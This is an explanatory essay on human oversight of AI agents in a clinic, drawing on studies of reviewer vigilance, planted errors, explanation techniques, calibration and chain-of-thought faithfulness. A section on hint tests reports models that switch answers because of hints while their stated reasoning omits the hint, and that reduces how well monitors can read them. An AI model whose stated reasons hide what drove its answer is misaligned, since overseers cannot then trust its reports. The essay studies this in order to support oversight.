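A trial published in November 2026 gave a more discouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them all as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Participants learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50% and finally zero.

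Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, the participants who had to answer first scored 52% and the others 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

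There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in the last block meant agreeing with the AI. The participants who answered first abandoned correct answers. They had not become worse at hearing murmurs, since their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they remembered the 96%. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes.

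An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case. In the last block the researchers also mismatched the sound and its image, so they can't tell which change caused the result. The participants knew almost nothing else about the patient, and the trial is too small to show that forcing does harm. It does show that making people form an opinion is not enough if they give it up as soon as a machine disagrees.

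Differences between the tasks may explain why forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds. Someone who sees a bowl of rice that the AI has missed has good reason to overrule it, while someone unsure whether they heard a murmur has little basis for overruling an AI with a reported accuracy of 96%. Experienced doctors with a full case history may be in a better position to do so. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither order reliably led to better diagnoses than the AI made alone.

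Cognitive forcing can also target the agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, one considered what would happen if a step changed, one did both, and one did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty outputs than those who considered changes. But none of the three groups that got questions did significantly better than the group that got none, and one adjusted analysis linked the assumption questions to lower accuracy. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, though they were less effective, so user ratings would be a poor basis for choosing between the two.

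A reviewer's recorded first view is an independent check only if the model doesn't see it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave language models 61 difficult cases along with a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some newer models hardly changed. Good reasoning from a clinician improved the results by 20.4 points, partly because the models repeated it. The clinic could keep the check independent and still use the doctor's reasoning by having the model write its draft before it sees the doctor's choice, then revise it once the doctor has seen where they disagree.

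### Planted errors, batches and rotation

Reviewers can't easily tell when their own attention is slipping, so Mitchell and colleagues also list remedies that don't depend on reviewers' judgement in the moment. One is to plant known errors. The clinic inserts a wrong dose into an occasional draft, records whether the doctor corrects it, and blocks the message if she tries to send it uncorrected. If she misses several, she gets a break, a different task or more training.

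Planted errors give the clinic an estimate it otherwise lacks of the share of errors its reviewers catch. But the estimate takes time. If one draft in 50 contains a planted error, a doctor has to review 1,000 drafts to see 20 planted errors. If she catches ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of errors the clinic thought to plant.

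Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. Telling doctors that the clinic planted some of the errors may reduce this problem, since they would know that not every error came from the model. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to judge performance. Doctors might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

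Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review. For example, the doctor could check a finished list of bookings instead of answering a prompt for each one. The batch should be short enough that she still reads carefully at the end.

Rotation moves people between reviewing and other work, or between doing a task with and without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, a doctor could answer her first ten messages each morning without drafts. This may not be enough, because the doctors in the Polish study were still doing many colonoscopies without the software when their detection rate fell. Regular practice may also need feedback, so the clinic could have a colleague compare some of the doctor's unaided replies with the drafts she would otherwise have seen.

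One way to keep reviewers motivated is to choose people who don't benefit from approving work quickly. A doctor who approves draft messages quickly gets home earlier, so she has a reason not to look for mistakes. A pharmacist with no messages of their own to clear could check the drafts that mention a drug. But the pharmacist has never met the patient and may miss an error the doctor would have spotted, so this works best for mistakes visible in the chart.

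Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these remedies, which they drew from research on automation and human–computer interaction. Nobody has yet shown how well the combination works for people overseeing agents.

### Leaving routine approvals to software

Companies could also ask people for fewer approvals by letting software handle routine ones and having people review only plans and high-stakes changes. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 programmers, software stopped far more dangerous commands than the people did. Similarly, the law professor Nicholson Price wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to check random samples once it is in use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He argues that this would reduce dependence on overstretched doctors and could expand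 access to care.

Under this arrangement, the doctor with 40 blood tests to book controls the rules rather than each booking. For example, she might let the agent book only overdue tests at the patient's usual clinic and never let it cancel an appointment. She also decides the cases the rules don't cover. This may give her more control than 40 prompts she barely reads, because a rule applies to every booking, however tired she is. But she has this control only if she can change the rules and finds out when they produce bad results. If the hospital or a vendor sets the rules, then the hospital or vendor has that control instead.

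Bainbridge observed that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, which is a risk when people are kept only for the important decisions. Operators who worked by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A doctor who sees only the one difficult booking in 40 lacks that background, so the agent should show her the patient's recent history along with the question. People also accept faulty plans, as Ghosh and colleagues' participants did, so reviewing plans instead of actions doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake.

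Someone also has to check the automated check, which missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Random samples can help. If a share e of bookings is wrong and an auditor who recognises every error examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 2% of bookings are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. An auditor who recognises only a third of the errors needs a sample of about 450 to have a 95% chance of catching one. Auditing therefore still depends on skilled people, but they can spend more time on each case than a doctor who has to answer a prompt between patients.

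A hospital can also look for patterns that no single doctor would see, such as a sudden drop in the number of heart murmurs the AI reports. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such malfunctions. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price says someone should monitor how well the person and the AI perform together over time. For the blood tests, the hospital could count how many overdue patients got the right test and how many bookings someone later had to cancel, then compare those figures with figures from the months before it introduced the agent.

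## What an explanation of a generated output can be

Suppose a patient with a swollen knee asks her doctor what she can take, and a model drafts a reply recommending ibuprofen for a week. Before sending it, the doctor may want to know why the model chose ibuprofen. The doctor may also want to know whether the software checked the patient's other drugs, which needs a different kind of answer.

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products and compiled a bank of questions that users might ask. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) then matched typical questions to explanation techniques. The table applies this idea to the reply about the knee.

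| The doctor's question | Technique | What she might see |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Action log | The software opened the medication list but not the clinic notes |
| Why this output? | Highlighted input | The words "swollen since Sunday" in the patient's message |
| Why this output? | The model's stated reasons | "Ibuprofen reduces swelling" |
| How sure is it? | Confidence display | Drug 90%, length of treatment 60% |
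| What would change it? | Contrasting alternative | With warfarin on the medication list, the draft recommends paracetamol |
| What can it not do? | Notice of limits | The list leaves out drugs from other hospitals |

Ordinary software can write the action log, so a language model cannot invent entries. But the log shows only that the software opened the medication list, not whether the list affected the draft.

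The notice of limits may matter most here. Suppose another hospital has prescribed the patient warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen dangerous. The log, the highlighted words and the stated reason would all look fine, and only the notice would prompt the doctor to ask about other drugs.

### Starting from the user's task

Human-centred explainability starts from who needs an explanation and what they are trying to do. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) introduced the approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, when most researchers were trying to show how a model works inside.

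Ehsan and Riedl applied it to language models in *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), after a relative of Ehsan's asked whether he could use ChatGPT for homework. They had ChatGPT summarise one of their own papers. The summary contained made-up author names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two, an error Ehsan himself almost missed. Knowing which of the model's neurons were active would not have helped a student notice the error.

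Ehsan and Riedl therefore judge an explanation by what the user can do with it, such as changing the request, contesting the result or deciding when not to use the system. Some of the most helpful information may come from outside the model. For example, the doctor might see that most of her colleagues deleted similar advice about ibuprofen, and why. The notice of limits follows another of their ideas, which they compare to a map of a house's Wi-Fi dead spots.

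*Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* (Koch and Fortes Rey, 2020) uses an online shop to illustrate the difference between system-centred and human-centred explanations. A system-centred explanation lists the data behind a suggestion, such as earlier purchases, while a human-centred one describes how the product fits what the customer is looking for now. The customer may find the human-centred explanation more helpful, but it could also be a sales pitch that has little to do with how the shop chose the product.

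### Why highlighting works badly for long text

The best-known ways of highlighting influential input come from work on classifiers. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, alter parts of the input and measure how much the prediction changes. If covering the dark edge of a mole lowers a classifier's estimate of cancer from 0.9 to 0.4, the edge influenced the prediction. Both methods require a numerical output, so they can't be applied directly to text such as a drafted reply.

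Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, get around this by turning the reply into a score. With access to the model's probabilities, they calculate how likely the model would be to write the original reply after a change to the input. Without that access, they generate a new reply and measure how similar it is to the original. The simplest version removes one sentence of the input at a time:

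influence of a sentence = score with the full input − score without the sentence

Suppose an identical reply scores 1. If the software removes the sentence about the swollen knee and the score falls to 0.6, that sentence has an influence of 0.4. Removing "thank you for your help" might lower the score only to 0.98, an influence of 0.02. On summaries and on questions about a given text, the researchers' methods identified influential passages more reliably than existing alternatives.

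A single score for an input sentence's influence on a whole reply can miss important changes. "Take 200 mg" and "take 800 mg" differ by one digit, so a general measure of similarity may rate them as nearly the same despite the fourfold difference in dose. The score also doesn't show which statement in the reply the sentence influenced. Scoring each word of a 150-word reply against each of 40 input sentences would show this, but it would produce 6,000 numbers.

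Sentences can also matter in combination. SHAP in its full form tests every combination, which for 40 sentences means about 1.1 trillion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the number of tests by combining only sentences that are close together and by breaking only a few important sentences into phrases or words. This could miss two distant sentences that matter only together. Because a generative model may give different replies to the same input, the software might also have to repeat each test to rule out chance.

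Even perfect highlighting would answer only part of the doctor's question. It could show that the knee mattered, but not why the model chose ibuprofen over paracetamol, and it can't highlight a drug missing from the list. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) argues that highlighting may be enough for sorting texts into classes, but that more complex tasks probably need more abstract explanations.

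### Testing what would change the output

A contrasting alternative shows the doctor what would have to be different for the draft to change. The software can find this out by editing the input and generating new drafts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this method in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). One AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses, then edits the prompt in a series of experiments to find the cause.

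In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that produced random numbers from 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although they weren't the maximum and minimum of the result. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently caused the error.

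An explanation like this is easy to check because it predicts what will happen after an edit. A clinic could add warfarin to the medication list and see whether the drafts still recommend ibuprofen. Each of the researchers' investigations cost about $1 to $2, which is cheap for a recurring error but probably too much to spend on every message.

A model can also simply state that it would have recommended paracetamol to a patient on warfarin, but this claim is untested. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably. But three tools that interpret a model's internal activity did not improve another model's predictions of which edits would matter.

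### Plausible, faithful and useful

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, faithful if it describes what produced the output, and useful if it helps the reader with their task. A good explanation has all three properties, but each can occur without the other two.

Suppose the interface explains the draft with "ibuprofen reduces swelling", but the model copied the recommendation from a sample reply in the clinic's prompt. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, and it isn't useful either, because the doctor already knows what ibuprofen does.

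A complete list of the calculations that led a model to generate the word "ibuprofen" would be a faithful explanation. But it would contain billions of numbers, so a doctor wouldn't recognize it as a reason and couldn't use it.

An explanation can also be useful by accident. Suppose the interface gives the patient's history of stomach ulcers as the reason for recommending ibuprofen. Ulcers are a reason to avoid ibuprofen, and the model would have written the same draft without that history. But the explanation reminds the doctor of the ulcers, and she deletes the recommendation.

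Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Ehsan and Riedl accept explanations that software produces without any access to the model's workings, as long as people can act on them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a faithful explanation has to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the output, although it can leave out minor details.

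The right standard depends on the task. To decide whether to send this draft, the doctor needs a sound medical reason, and it matters little whether that reason played a part in producing the draft. But a reason that played no part will mislead her if she wants to predict when the software will make a similar mistake, and it will mislead an engineer who wants to correct the problem.

Barez and colleagues are mainly concerned about the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They had a language model classify 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the main method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model reached its answer. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

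### The hint test

A model can describe its own work wrongly even when its answer is right. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model combined a remembered pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size with a more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

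Researchers can rarely trace a model's calculations in this much detail. The hint test needs only the model's input and output:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

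The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In the doctor's inbox, the hint might be a patient's remark that antibiotics cured her neighbour's cough. If adding the remark changes the draft's recommendation from rest to antibiotics, but the stated reasons include only the patient's symptoms, the explanation fails the test.

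Models sometimes switch answers by chance. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time without being influenced by a hint, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when researchers added one. The hint may therefore have had no effect in a few of the apparent failures.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of the test in 2023. They rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter, according to Barez and colleagues. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

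Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, mention hints that influence their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hints. The table compares some of the faithfulness rates. Young measured them in two ways, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and with a keyword search backed up by a panel of three other models.

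| Model | Chen and colleagues | Young, Claude as judge | Young, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate ranges from 39% to almost 95%, so a single figure for a model means little. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', which may have made the models more likely to mention them. The rate also depends on the judge, because a model can mention a hint in passing without presenting it as a reason. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model.

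How often models mentioned an influential hint also depended on the kind of hint. With Claude as the judge, they mentioned 79.4% of those that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those from a professor, and 35.5% of those saying that the model had given the same answer before. A patient's inbox is more likely to contain an expert's opinion or an earlier reply than a stolen answer key, so the average rate may overstate how often a model would mention such influences to the doctor.

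A user may not see the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither place. A short justification below a draft could therefore leave out an influence that the model had mentioned in its chain of thought.

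Whether a model states what influenced its answer can also depend on where the information came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as their political views. Every model was less likely to state that it was adapting its answer when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. An agent that looks things up in a patient's record works with similar material, though the study didn't include medical records.

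Newer commercial models have the same weakness to different degrees. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) measured how often each of 11 models followed a simple hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often the model chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but only 3 for GPT-OSS-120B. When understanding the hint required a difficult calculation, most models rarely followed it without mentioning it. The chain of thought may therefore be more informative for hard problems than for a simple recommendation such as ibuprofen, which a model can produce without written reasoning.

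Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that influenced a model. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once, although more samples made little difference for hints in metadata. They also took explanations that didn't mention the hint and replaced each with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the model's answer more than 20% of the time, so in those cases the explanation had contributed to the answer.

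This is a good reason not to treat a failed hint test as proof that the whole explanation is invented. It helps the doctor less, because she sees one explanation rather than 16. If that explanation leaves out the neighbour's antibiotics, she doesn't know to discount them.

### How sure the system is

A confidence display can help the doctor decide which parts of a draft to check first. The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to have the model generate one, such as "90% sure" or "probably". But this estimate is also generated text, and a developer can make its wording more or less cautious through training or prompting.

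Software can also use the probabilities the model calculates as it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If "200" has a probability of 0.95 as the next token in a dose, the model strongly favours that number. The probability of a whole reply is much less informative, because it shrinks as the text gets longer. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole reply is

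0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but one low-probability dose can then be overlooked among 199 high-probability words. Token probabilities also partly reflect wording. A model may split its probability between "twice a day" and "every 12 hours", although the two phrases give practically the same advice.

Another method is to generate several drafts and compare what they recommend. If eight of ten drafts recommend ibuprofen, the agreement is 80%. This measure depends less on wording, but the software has to write ten drafts and identify which ones mean the same thing. High agreement can also be misleading, because a model with an incomplete medication list may make the same mistake in all ten.

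Whichever method the software uses, its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the claims with a confidence of 90%, about 90% should be correct. Suppose a clinic checks 200 factual claims from its drafts:

| Displayed confidence | Claims | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0 points |
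| 50% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims:

(100 × 10 + 50 × 0 + 50 × 10) / 200 = 7.5 percentage points

The errors in the top row are the most serious for the doctor. She would expect 5 mistakes among those 100 claims, but there are 15, and these are the claims she is least likely to check. Poor calibration is a known problem with neural networks, according to *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, and researchers have developed ways to correct it. The clinic could display 85% instead of 95%, though it would have to repeat the check when the model or the type of message changed.

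Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a display is useful. The model was right about 150 of the 200 claims, so software that showed 75% for every claim would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the doctor decide which ones to check. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The display in the table is less well calibrated than one that shows 75% every time, but it scores slightly better, at 0.184 compared with 0.188.

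The clinic can calculate these scores only for claims it can mark as right or wrong, such as a dose or a test result, and not for how much reassurance a worried patient needs. A confidence figure for the whole reply would therefore be hard to interpret.

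## Whether explanations help people judge outputs

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will rely on the system more appropriately. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. An explanation shows how the system reached its answer.
2. The user can tell whether that reasoning makes sense.
3. Answers with sensible reasoning are usually right, and answers with poor reasoning are usually wrong.
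4. The user therefore accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

Explanations can fail to help people judge outputs in several ways. Generated explanations are often unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect how the system reached its answer. A doctor may be too rushed to read the explanation, or may know too little about a drug to judge it. Sensible reasoning can also accompany bad advice. For example, a system might recommend ibuprofen because it reduces swelling, which is true, but a patient who takes warfarin shouldn't have it.

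### Explanations that increase agreement

Early experiments seemed to support the argument, because people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI alone 87%. People with the AI's help reached 75%, so they would have done better by copying all of the AI's answers. An explanation that only made people more likely to follow the AI would have produced the same kind of improvement.

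Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

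On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

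The logic questions most closely resemble the doctor's situation. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same style as the arguments for the right ones, and language models can also defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

Bansal and colleagues also showed people evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find a better one. In the beer review task, 70% of participants who saw passages highlighted by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, so a company that tested its design with a satisfaction survey would probably have kept the explanations.

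Book reviews were a partial exception. Explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate on these reviews when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on them without help, and the researchers suspect that seeing obvious mistakes made participants more sceptical.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, rather than automatically trusting anything that comes with a reason. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it.

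The doctor faces the same trade-off. Let p be the chance that a draft is wrong, L the harm of sending a wrong draft, and c the cost of checking it, with L and c both in minutes of her time. If a check finds every mistake, it is worthwhile when

pL > c

Suppose she thinks 5% of drafts are wrong and would give up 40 minutes to avoid sending a wrong one. Sending a draft unchecked is then as bad, on average, as losing 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes, so she checks only if checking takes less than that.

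| Draft | Explanation | Minutes to check without it | Minutes to check with it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms an appointment | "You asked for a Tuesday" | 0.5 | 0.5 | Checks either way |
| Recommends ibuprofen | "Ibuprofen reduces swelling" | 4 | 4 | Sends it unchecked either way |
| Recommends ibuprofen | The patient's current drugs, with known interactions | 4 | 1 | Checks only if she has the explanation |

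Only the list of drugs changes what she does. If avoiding a mistake were worth 100 minutes to her instead of 40, she would spend up to five minutes on a check and wouldn't need the list. If only 1% of drafts were wrong, she would spend no more than 24 seconds, so she would skip even the one-minute check. The patient bears most of the harm and might value avoiding a mistake much more than she does.

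Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve by eye, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In an exploratory version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people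 who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

The results mostly fit the account, although the researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too. But a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because every mistake in it is visible, whereas a language model that recommends the wrong drug can give a reason with no visible flaw.

### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. For example, a proposed route through a maze is easy to check even when the maze is hard to solve. Similarly, a user can verify that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm from one highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia. But highlighting "the special effects wowed me" doesn't let the user verify that a film review is positive, because the reviewer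 may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld compared 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence was enough without an explanation. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already available, so the comparison doesn't independently test their claim about verifiability.

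An explanation can often show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right answer is. An impossible route shows that the AI has made a mistake, but not that the maze has no solution. A list of interactions can show the doctor that ibuprofen is unsafe, but not that it is the best choice when it is safe. Fok and Weld expect that if an AI has to find the exit with the shortest route, showing its chosen route won't help people much, but showing the shortest route to every exit will. By the same reasoning, a doctor who wants to know whether ibuprofen is the best option needs to see how it compares with paracetamol.

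The user also needs enough knowledge to do the check. A doctor who sees warfarin and ibuprofen on the same list knows why the combination is a problem, but a patient may not.

Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. A person may guess the answer to a puzzle and prove it afterwards. The proof doesn't describe how they found the answer, but it still shows that the answer is right.

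Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell when it is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so their accuracy with the AI is

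Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Both rely on the AI almost perfectly by the usual definition, yet Blake gets nearly half the images wrong. The definition also depends on luck. If two identical loan applicants get the same recommendation and only one repays, following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

Fok and Weld prefer to define appropriate reliance as following the AI whenever it is more likely than the person to be right. This definition avoids judging people by luck, but someone who always follows a generally better AI could meet it without catching any of the AI's mistakes. They therefore consider the accuracy of the person and the AI together the better measure.

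### Reasons and sources from a language model

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affect people who don't know the answer. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

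| Share of participants who gave the AI's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| AI was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 percentage points, although most participants never opened a link. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction.

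The better display depends on how accurate the AI is. Giving people both, rather than sources alone, led them to accept 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers but also 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. If these effects carried over to an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, sources alone would be better only when accepting a wrong answer did at least about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A difference that large is plausible for a question about a dangerous drug combination, but not for one about the clinic's opening hours.

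Explanations also made people less inclined to ask further questions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants would probably have asked a follow-up question, but only 28% would have if the answer came with an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans were said to live in Brazil, but the population figures given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. Even so, participants usually accepted an answer when its explanation contained evidence against it. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight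 such contradictions.

### Telling users how sure the model is

A model can also warn users that its answer may be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most had access to an AI that answered half of the questions correctly.

People who saw an AI's answers without warnings got 64% right. When half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, got 74% right, at least as good as any other group. They also took less time than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings.

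The researchers placed the warnings at random, so the warnings did not indicate which answers were wrong. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person warning raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same, random warnings would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 26% of the time. A more accurate AI would have to warn users selectively. The first-person warnings also made people less willing to use the system, so doctors might stop reading AI drafts if a clinic put these warnings on every one.

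The wording of an answer also affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may not mean much, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large to be chance.

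Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. They calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, then showed people the question and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In an invented example, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but someone who reads its fluent explanation estimates 95%.

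Across the experiments, the 301 participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The researchers also varied the wording to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study mainly measured what people believed about an answer, so it is weaker evidence of whether they would have acted on it.

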